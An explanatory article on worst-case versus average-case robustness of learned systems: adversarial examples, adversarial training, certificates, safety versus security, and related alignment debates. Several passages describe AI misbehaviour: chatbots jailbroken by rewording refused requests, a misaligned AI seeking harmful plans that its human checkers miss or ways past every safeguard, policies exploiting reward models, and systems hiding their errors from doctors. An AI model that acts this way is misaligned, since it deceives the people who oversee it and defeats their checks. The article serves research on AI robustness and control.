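# Worst-case security guarantees and general safety in learned systems, and the trade-off with average performance

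## What do worst case and average case, security and safety, mean for a learned system?

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots are learned systems. Their developers mostly train and score them on average performance, meaning how often they give a good answer to the kind of input they usually receive. Security researchers look instead at the worst input an attacker can find. A system with an excellent average may fail on nearly every input once someone sets out to make it fail.

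Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build systems that work even in the worst case. Their work raises the questions of whether such a system is therefore safe in general, including when nobody is attacking it, and how much the protection reduces ordinary performance. The answers depend on a few terms that different fields use differently.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Take a classifier, a system that assigns each input x (a photograph, say) to a category, and let y be the right category. A loss function L(x, y) measures how bad the classifier's answer is. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Standard risk is the expected loss on inputs drawn at random from the distribution on which the developers test the system:

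standard risk = E[ L(x, y) ]

With a loss of 0 or 1 this is just the error rate. Robust risk adds an adversary, who sees each input first and may alter it. Write δ for the alteration and Δ for the set of alterations the adversary may make:

robust risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compare the formulas for standard and robust risk, then prove that for some tasks no classifier can do very well on both. Robust risk is never lower than standard risk, because the adversary may leave an input unchanged.

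An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "cat" or "dog". Each photograph is a list of 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. It labels 98 of 100 test photographs correctly, so its standard risk is 0.02.

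Now suppose an adversary can change each brightness value by at most 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. To make the classifier label a cat as a dog, the adversary lowers every value with a weight of +1 and raises every value with a weight of −1. Each change moves the total by only 0.01, but all 10,000 changes move it in the same direction, so together they move it by 100 (leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white). If 90 of the 98 correctly classified photographs had totals less than 100 away from zero, the adversary can cause all 90 to be misclassified. Adding the 2 that were already wrong gives 92 errors, a robust risk of 0.92. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 1, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

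The arithmetic comes from the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, who also explain why the result is unsurprising. Ordinary training minimises average loss, and no term in that objective refers to an adversary, so there is no reason to expect the trained system to resist one.

Real image classifiers behave much like the invented one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinarily trained model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs and 0.0% of the attacked ones. The top entry, which its developers trained for robustness, correctly classifies 93.68% of the unaltered photographs and 73.71% of the attacked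 ones.

Despite the phrase "worst case", robust risk is still an average, taken over inputs after an adversary has found the worst version of each one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish it from worst-case risk, which is the highest loss on any input that could ever occur. Worst-case risk is the relevant measure when a single catastrophic error is unacceptable, but computing it would mean searching the whole space of inputs and already knowing the right answer to each. Robust risk is a workable substitute because a small change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat, so the right answer is already known. However, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that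 are easiest to attack.

### Threat models and adversarial examples

The set Δ is part of what security researchers call a threat model, which specifies what an adversary may change, what it knows and what counts as a failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses nearly the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

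The adversary's goal depends on the setting. It may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malicious program wants a virus scanner to pass it as harmless, and gains nothing if the scanner flags a harmless program. A white-box adversary knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a black-box adversary can at most send it inputs and look at the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The adversary's capabilities mostly concern how much it may change the input. Image research usually limits how much each pixel may change, but such a limit makes little sense for the virus scanner, where the attacker may rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage.

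Jung and Szyller give a typical complete specification of a threat model. Their adversary knows the architecture, the parameters and the defence, acts only once the model is in use, and may add to an input any change below a fixed size. The adversary may not alter the training data, so a defence built for this threat model is not guaranteed to work against an attacker who adds corrupted examples to the training set. The specification also makes a claim of robustness testable. If developers claim that their model withstands changes up to a certain size, measured in a certain way, an attack within those limits disproves the claim. An attack outside the limits may show that the defence is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

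An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) includes a well-known one, a photograph of a tabby cat altered so that Google's InceptionV3 image classifier labels it guacamole, though a person still plainly sees a cat. Rotating the picture slightly restores the right label, so the error depends on a very particular input. A camera would be unlikely to produce that input by accident, but an attacker who controls the image file can supply it every time. The same group later made sturdier examples, including a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

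### Adversarial training

The standard defence follows directly from the formula for robust risk. Instead of choosing parameters θ that minimise average loss, developers choose parameters that minimise the loss after the adversary has done its worst:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its now usual form, drawing on a statistical tradition that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. The inner "max" is the attacker's problem and the outer "min" is the trainer's. In practice, the computer alternates between them. For each batch of training examples, it searches for the most damaging allowed change to each example given the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples.

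Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the search. The procedure repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves the allowed set, the procedure moves the input back to the nearest point inside. Searches from many random starting points ended at about the same loss, which they took as evidence, though not proof, that the search was coming close to the true maximum. They said that isolated, much worse inputs might still exist. Their trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

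### A certificate and a test that found nothing

The 45.8% figure is the share of photographs the model still classified correctly under the particular attacks tested. Adding a stronger attack could lower the figure but not raise it. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about risk: any particular attack gives a lower bound on robust risk, and the true value may be much higher. Standard risk doesn't have this problem, because a few thousand random inputs give an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low.

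Random testing is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a tester almost certainly couldn't tell this system from one that never fails.

A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set causes a stated failure. It covers all the attacks the threat model allows, including those nobody has invented yet. The cat-and-dog classifier is simple enough to certify by hand. No allowed change can move its total by more than 100, so any photograph whose total is more than 100 from zero keeps its label. This certifies eight of the correctly classified photographs.

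A neural network has no such simple sum, so researchers need other methods. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each layer could take under any allowed change to the input. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and has the classifier vote on them. A large enough majority implies that small changes cannot overturn the result. Its certificates hold with high probability, not certainty, and they apply to the voting version of the classifier, not to the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, since an input may be safe against larger changes than the method can prove.

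A certificate and a test can also be combined to bound a model's accuracy under attack from below and above. One older entry on RobustBench, a small five-layer network, classifies 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. It classifies 32.64% correctly under the attacks tested, and its developers can prove that it will classify at least 32.24% correctly under any attack the threat model allows. The true figure must lie between those two numbers, which are less than half a percentage point apart. Most models on RobustBench have only the figure from the attacks.

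Jung and Szyller note that one counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, but a single new failure does not contradict a claim of 90% robust accuracy, because that claim already allows for failures.

A certificate rules out only the kind of failure it is defined for. Most certificates for image classifiers prove that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same category for every input, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. In the cat-and-dog example, if one of the two misclassified photographs has a total 150 on the wrong side of zero, the same arithmetic certifies that its wrong label will not change. Scores such as the 32.24% above avoid this problem by counting only photographs that the model also classifies correctly. That requires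 correct labels, which are available for the test set but not for photographs classified in actual use.

### Safety and security

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long distinguished safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns malicious people. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. For them, safety aims to prevent harm a system does to its surroundings, and security aims to protect the system from hostile outsiders.

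Safety and security call for different mathematics. Accidents have fairly stable frequencies, so safety engineers can collect data and estimate probabilities, though rare events may still surprise them. Attackers adapt and target the weakest point. Qi and colleagues imagine a fault that occurs by accident one time in a million. An attacker who controls the route to it can trigger it every time. In a service with a million uses a day, accidents would cause about one failure daily, while an attacker could cause as many as they like. Safety work therefore tends to minimise something like standard risk, and security work something like robust risk.

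Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public formula. Bob repeats the computation, and if the numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match. For that, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The code also catches accidental garbling, so here protecting against an attacker also protects against noise. But it detects only changes made in transit, so if Alice wrote down the wrong dose of a medicine, the message will still pass Bob's check.

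Lin and colleagues use intent to distinguish AI safety, the avoidance of unintended harm under uncertainty, from AI security, resilience against intentional attacks. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but insecure because someone can hack it remotely, while a medical system may protect its data well but still harm patients through biased recommendations. Either kind of failure can lead to the other. A hacked car can crash, and an attacker can exploit a chatbot's tendency to trust whatever text it reads. Intent is not always easy to establish. Qi and colleagues, for example, mention casual users who give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, which is not quite an accident or an attack.

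Worst case and average case don't correspond exactly to security and safety. A car manufacturer may want a worst-case bound for a vision system because it fears one catastrophic error, even with no attacker in mind. A bank may plan for fraud using its average yearly losses.

The usage of "safety" and "security" remains unsettled. According to Qi and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues classed many security problems as safety problems in 2021, while Thacker treated safety as part of security in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use among the risks that safety covers, but a US National Science Foundation programme for safety research expressly excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, which adds to the confusion in translation.

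Here, security means protection against deliberate attempts to cause harm to a system or through it. Safety means the absence of serious harm from the system's behaviour, whatever the cause. The hacked car that crashes is a failure of both. The biased medical system is unsafe however well it resists attack. A thief who copies a model's parameters has breached its security but has not yet made its behaviour less safe.

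## Why would a system that is safe in the worst case be safe in general?

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini briefly made the argument in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Carlini observed that a chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and then answer it once the user rewords it. An alignment researcher may worry less about such users than about a model that happens to learn to deceive people without anyone attacking it. Carlini argued that attacks are a good way to study that danger too, because any input the model receives by accident is one that an adversary could have chosen on purpose. If people who are trying hard to make the model deceive its users cannot do it, the model will not deceive them by accident either.

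Carlini and colleagues had earlier made the argument in writing, as a reason to study attacks even where attackers are unlikely. They doubt that many people could profit from making self-driving cars misread road signs, but they still give a car's vision system as an example of a system to test in the worst case, because real surroundings vary in ways that are hard to predict. Their conclusion is a little weaker than the one in the talk, because they treat a powerful adversary's failure as "strong evidence" rather than proof that the system will not misbehave by chance.

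### Two inequalities

Since robust risk is never lower than standard risk for the same model, a low robust risk puts a ceiling on standard risk:

E[ L(x, y) ] ≤ E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

If an adversary can make a classifier mislabel at most 3% of photographs, the classifier also mislabels at most 3% when nobody interferes. The same limit applies to accidental changes, such as dust on a lens or noise in a sensor, as long as they change the photograph no more than the adversary may. This is because the worst allowed change does at least as much damage as any other. The developers don't need to know how often dust or noise occurs.

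The 3% is an average over the test photographs, though, and may not hold for photographs of another kind. A guarantee for a whole set of inputs is stronger. Let S be the set, and suppose that no input in S makes the system fail. Every failure must then come from an input outside S, so

P(failure) ≤ P(input outside S)

A worst-case guarantee over a set of inputs S holds no matter how often each input in S occurs. Random tests that find no failures are evidence of safety only for the mix of inputs tested.

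How often inputs fall outside S matters a great deal. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 does. Over a million uses, the system will receive about 1,000 unprotected inputs, and it could fail on all of them without violating the guarantee. It may fail on far fewer, such as 1 in 50, or about 20 in total, but showing that would require some other kind of evidence. An attacker who can choose the input will choose one outside S.

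Engineers who write software for cars have a rule of thumb that leads to the same conclusion. *MISRA C, for Security's Sake!* (Bagnara, 2017) states it as "Unsafe + Connected ⟹ Insecure". Many of the faults that make a program dangerous by accident also give an attacker a way in once the program is connected to the outside world. One example is a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The rule implies that a connected program that is secure must also be safe.

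Bagnara also gives some evidence that the two kinds of fault overlap. MISRA C is a set of rules for writing critical programs in C, and engineers know it mainly as a safety standard. Its 2012 edition fully covered 40 of the 46 rules in an international standard for secure C code and partly covered two more. Fourteen extra guidelines were enough to cover all 46. But the rule of thumb depends on faults that an outsider can trigger. If engineers specify brakes that are too weak for the car, the car will be unsafe even if the software follows the specification perfectly and resists every hacker.

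### What the argument takes for granted

Nobody disputes the inequalities. The doubts concern whether a real system meets their conditions.

A worst-case guarantee has to define the failure that matters. For image classifiers this is fairly easy, since a wrong label is a failure. Carlini points out that alignment researchers have no such definition. They would need a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and nobody knows how to write one. A proof that a chatbot never prints certain words would be a worst-case guarantee, but the chatbot could still give the instructions in other words.

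The set S also has to contain the inputs that the system will receive. John D. Cook gives an example in *Minimizing worst case error* (2020). A programmer writes a polynomial that computes the sine of any number from 0 to 2π, and correctly states that the worst-case error is below 0.00000001. Then a user enters a number larger than 2π. The sine always stays between −1 and 1, but the polynomial grows without limit, so the error does too. Engineers of autonomous machines try to avoid this problem by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine may run. This helps only if the machine stays within those conditions.

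The guarantee also needs a proof, or a search thorough enough to find any failure. Carlini's talk describes a published defence that seemed to resist its developers' own attack completely, but changing one character in the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 5%.

Finally, the system in use has to be the one the developers tested. If they retrain it, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to new tools, the old proof may not apply.

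### Judging one system and choosing between two

The inequalities relate the standard risk and robust risk of a single system, so they do not show that the system with the better worst case also has the better average. Suppose system A makes errors on 1% of ordinary inputs and on 60% when an adversary interferes, while system B makes errors on 10% and 30%. Each system's robust risk is an upper bound on its standard risk, but a developer who chooses by the worst case will pick B, which makes ten times as many errors as A when nobody is attacking.

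An algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee can perform worse in practice, and computer scientists have known examples for decades. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, Tim Roughgarden's review of how researchers compare algorithms, describes several. The best known concerns linear programming, the problem of maximizing or minimizing a quantity within linear constraints. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, routinely solves such problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The ellipsoid method has a proven limit on its running time that grows far more slowly, yet it cannot compete with the simplex method in practice.

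Sometimes all the options have the same worst case. A computer keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and it needs a rule for what to discard when the cache is full. For every rule that makes no random choices, there is a sequence of requests for which the requested data is never in the cache. All such rules therefore have the same worst case, although discarding the least recently used item usually works better than discarding the item that has been there longest.

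Roughgarden still considers a good worst-case guarantee the best thing an algorithm can have, because its users don't need to know which inputs matter to them. Using a fixed standard avoids the problem of ranking systems by their worst case when none of them does well. Commenters on Buck Shlegeris's essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* noted that a solution that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the solution with the best worst case may not be acceptable at all. If the standard is an error rate of at most 5%, neither A nor B meets it under attack, and a system that did would also meet it in ordinary use. Such systems may be hard to find. One commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible to solve, and suggested adding them sparingly.

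### When one failure is too many

Average performance is a poor guide to safety when a single failure can do irreparable damage. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives it a success rate of 99.9999%. Over a year it takes 3.65 million actions, and if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 97%. This figure also depends on the one-in-a-million rate staying the same when the system's surroundings change.

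No system can be expected to avoid every mistake, so some alignment researchers separate benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system handles something unfamiliar badly, perhaps by behaving erratically or doing what an attacker wants. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. People can often tolerate benign failures if the system does not control anything critical. Malign failures are more dangerous because the system uses its abilities to make the outcome worse. A hospital might accept a diagnostic system that sometimes misjudges a rare disease, but not one that hides its misjudgements from the doctors.

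A worst-case guarantee against malign failures alone may be easier to achieve than one against all errors, but the line between malign failures and other errors is blurred. For example, a system might have a slightly wrong picture of what its users want and search hard for the plan that best fits that picture. Its error is a kind of incompetence, but it is also pursuing the wrong goal.

Good average performance is enough when no small set of decisions matters much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls these situations low-stakes in *Low stakes alignment*. If the system begins to behave badly, its developers collect new examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. They do not have to foresee every difficult input, because they can train on the inputs the system receives.

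Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the developers can retrain the system on the results. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acted as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

If ρ = 1 and k = 100, and we ignore the constant, the limit after a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The total keeps rising, but the average loss falls towards zero. If one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the limit would be useless.

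Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for gradient descent, the standard training method, when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no dips above the lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano has only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour for them. A process can also be harmful even if each decision in it does little harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. Conditions could still get steadily worse if people did not understand what each step was doing, because they would not know which ones to correct.

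Developers also have to show that the stakes really are low, and this again involves worst-case reasoning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent whose legitimate outputs are research papers is safe to use. It assumes that the agent will make errors at some rate. Since the developers cannot tell where the errors will fall or what they will do, it treats each one as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. It then argues that the agent can affect the world only through what leaves its data centre, and that the agent cannot take enough bad actions in a short time to cause unacceptable harm. The argument therefore relies on continued training to keep the average error rate low, but assumes the worst case for the harm from each error.

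### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris argues that people in AI safety often conflate several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. The clearest reason is that something is actively searching for a way to make the system fail. If a misaligned AI proposes plans and ten clever people check them, the AI will look for a harmful plan that the ten will miss, so the check is not safe just because harmful plans are a tiny share of all possible plans.

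In other cases nothing is searching, but most of the possibilities are bad, so a random choice will probably be bad too. The chance of a good outcome then depends on the share of possibilities that are good. If half were good, the chance would be about half.

Cryptographers design for the worst case even when they don't expect it. When they looked for a way for two people to communicate privately, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they knew this is usually untrue. A method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, but a method designed for friendlier conditions may fail under worse ones. This reasoning is very close to the argument from chance and has the same limit, which is that the pessimistic assumption must include the easier situation. For example, encryption that defeats every eavesdropper does not keep a message private if the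 recipient publishes it.

Other reasons concern where effort does the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding disaster rises with progress along a logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. When the chance of success is p, a little extra progress raises it in proportion to p × (1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50%. On this model, people who think disaster is unlikely should prepare for situations somewhat worse than they expect, and people who think it is likely should concentrate on situations better than they expect.

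Many small dangers can also add up. If there are 100 independent ways for a project to end in disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%, so it may be worth removing them one by one even though each sounds far-fetched. Shlegeris also lists the planning fallacy, the tendency to be too optimistic about one's own projects.

The difference between these reasons matters when someone objects that a scenario is unlikely. A cryptographer can agree and still guard against it, but someone who believes that most possible AI systems are dangerous has to argue about how likely it is.

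### Is there an adversary?

The argument implies that worst-case safety is sufficient for general safety, not that it is necessary. A system can be safe in practice even if an attack on it would succeed. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) defends this view by comparing machine learning with human perception. Visitors to a zoo can normally trust their eyes, even though someone could fool them by painting mules to look like zebras. On this view, a system's safety depends on how likely an attack is where the system is used. Developers can make an attack less likely by keeping adversaries away from the system instead of making the model itself robust.

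Some safety engineers already judge robustness by the inputs a system is likely to meet in use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and resistance to natural variation, such as sensor noise. For its example autonomous system, it treats attacks as not relevant and asks for evidence only about natural variation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes that a model is perfectly robust in the worst case only if it withstands every alteration of every input, which will very rarely be achievable. It therefore takes account of the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use.

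Estimating reliability from the frequencies of different inputs is reasonable when the inputs come from nature and their frequencies are well known. But it gives up the main advantage of a worst-case guarantee, which is that nobody has to know the frequencies. If the surroundings change or an outsider gains access, the estimate may be wrong without anyone noticing.

In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), an essay about public policy, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues more broadly that people who reason from the worst case focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know, and so favour fears that would make a good film plot. This criticism partly applies to learned systems, since somebody has to decide which failures and inputs a guarantee covers. It applies much less to the inequalities themselves, which hold for any choice of S.

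A more technical objection is that gradient descent does not search for dangerous models. Shlegeris argues that if a few of the many models training could produce are dangerous, how common they are matters more than whether they exist at all. Once training has produced a misaligned model, though, that model may search for ways past every safeguard, so blocking only some of them achieves little. Shlegeris admits to having confused these two situations until shortly before writing the essay.

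Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the safety properties of powerful systems have to withstand an adversary. Sceptics ask where the hostile pressure would come from if the developers have not built a hostile system, and the usual reply is that ordinary optimisation can produce it. Suppose a planner carries out whichever plan an evaluator scores highest, and one plan in a million is harmful but gets a top score by mistake. A developer who checks 1,000 random plans has a 99.9% chance of finding none of these. A planner that searches 10 million will find about ten, and it is likely to choose one of them because they score so highly. The search therefore has the same effect as an attack on the evaluator, even though no part of the system is malicious.

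The sceptics answer that developers need not build such a planner. They could restrict a planner to plans that resemble earlier successful ones, or make it uncertain about its goal so that extreme plans look unattractive. Humans get by without perfectly robust values, partly because they do not go looking for situations that would corrupt them. Those who favour a security approach largely agree that nobody should build a system that searches for ways around its own safeguards, but they are less confident that developers can avoid building one by accident. The sceptics' answer is persuasive for a system with limited search, but it becomes weaker as the search widens, because the system is then more likely to find rare errors in the evaluator.

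### Helper systems and their critics

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI applied this reasoning to how developers train AI. The essay starts from the fact that most alignment methods use one or more helper systems to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a sample of a chatbot's answers, and a helper called a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If some bad answers get high scores, training rewards the chatbot for finding them. Reward models for language give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty that discourages the chatbot from straying far from its earlier behaviour.

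FAR.AI estimates how serious the problem is from the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. It subjectively rates the risk as high when the helper supplies the training signal, including in methods where AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples, or when the helper only inspects the finished system. Even then, if developers keep adjusting and retraining a system until it passes inspection, the process can favor systems that exploit the helper.

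The essay also concedes that if the main system has the right goals, it is not necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it. FAR.AI is more worried about weak helpers, because they can give the main system the wrong goals. In 2023 it estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. One critic objected that this definition leaves unclear whether a system also counts as robust if people could exploit it but nobody is going to try.

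The main criticism was that human feedback already corrects helper models such as the reward model. When a chatbot learns to exploit its reward model, raters see the strange answers and mark them down, and the developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the answers the chatbot currently gives. On this view, a weak helper means that people have to supply more ratings, but it doesn't make the result unsafe. The critics added that larger models had so far needed fewer ratings for the same improvement, and that some newer training methods don't use a separate reward model.

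Defenders of FAR.AI's position accepted much of this for ordinary chatbots, but doubted that the number of extra ratings would stay manageable. If people have to correct the exploits one at a time, they might need exponentially more ratings than if the reward model learned the general lesson from a few. They also pointed out that the repair depends on raters who can recognise a bad answer, and the methods FAR.AI rates as high-risk include those that developers intend for work too complex for people to judge unaided.

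The critics were also assuming low stakes in Christiano's sense, meaning that people can see bad behaviour and correct it before it does lasting damage. Raters can do this when a chatbot writes a strange answer, but an agent that can move money or change other computers' software may do irreversible harm before anyone has rated its actions.

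## Does a guarantee protect against failures it was not written for?

A worst-case guarantee covers only the inputs in its set S and the failure it was written for, but its protection might extend further. A classifier that nobody can fool with tiny pixel changes may have learned what a cat looks like, in which case it should also cope better with fog or a cheap camera. Researchers have tested this many times since 2019, mostly on adversarially trained models rather than certified ones.

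### Noise, blur and fog

To measure how classifiers handle everyday damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. Write c for a corruption and f for the classifier. Their measure is

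corruption robustness = E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Nobody tailors the corruption to the classifier, so this is a form of average-case performance. A companion test measures how often the classifier changes its answer during a short sequence in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-18, a common network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the picture gradually changed in scale.

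Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a network that its developers had fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against small changes to pixels. Other researchers had already broken this defence in 2018, but the network still changed its answers about 41% less often on a smaller version of the frame test, and it improved on noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. A defence can therefore help against accidents even if it does little against an attacker. The frame test measures only consistency, though, so a network that gave every frame the same wrong label would get a perfect score.

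Qi and colleagues cite this result when they discuss chatbots. They argue that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though attackers easily get around the training and some critics conclude that it is worthless. They say developers should measure its effects on accidents and on attacks separately.

Adversarial training, which has held up better against attackers, helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of photographs that three of the models classified correctly, averaged over five levels of corruption severity.

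| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 85 | 71 |
| Changed contrast | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |
| Changed brightness | 95 | 87 | 96 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 81 | 86 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised the error rate in fog from 10% to 27%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system will operate in fog. Yin and colleagues also divided the adversarially trained model's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary model's and averaged the ratios. By that measure, the adversarially trained model was 8% worse.

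Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies are fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next, while low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture. Random noise has much of its energy in high frequencies, and blur removes them. Fog and contrast mostly affect low frequencies. An ordinary classifier uses both high and low frequencies, including fine detail that people can hardly see. Adversarial training makes it rely less on fine detail and more on the gradual changes that fog disturbs. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise of a fixed size at chosen frequencies. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained classifier did far better with high-frequency noise.

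The explanation has limits. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on artificial noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The best model in the table used AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on unaltered photographs, not for resistance to an adversary. Yin and colleagues had removed the brightness and contrast transformations so that the model would not be trained on changes that were also in the test.

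These results don't contradict the inequality between robust and standard risk. Heavy fog changes a photograph far more than the usual threat models allow, so it lies outside S.

### New photographs

Computer-generated fog in a photograph is still an artificial change. Photographs from a new source differ naturally, in ways that nobody has written down, such as the choice of objects, lighting and angle. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether resistance to artificial changes predicts resistance to natural ones.

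They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better classifier usually does better on every test. They used 78 ordinary models to predict a model's score on the new photographs from its score on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is how far its actual score on the new photographs exceeds the predicted score. For example, if ordinary models that score 75% on the old photographs typically score 63% on the new ones, a model that scores 75% on the old and 66% on the new has an effective robustness of 3 points.

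One of the new collections was ImageNetV2, built by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. Excluding the ordinary models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had practically no correlation with robustness to attack (−0.05) and a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions. Training on much larger and more varied collections helped most reliably, but only modestly. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected 8.6.

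Adversarial training did better on two other tests. The first used neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person, and scored each classifier on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models scored higher than expected, by 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Differences between neighbouring frames are the natural change most like a small attack, so some transfer is unsurprising. But these models started from a lower accuracy, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, still got fewer of the worst frames right than the ordinary version, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

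The other test, ImageNet-R, shows objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points higher than expected and 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. A painting differs from a photograph more in texture than in shape, so a model that has learned to ignore fine detail may have an advantage on these images.

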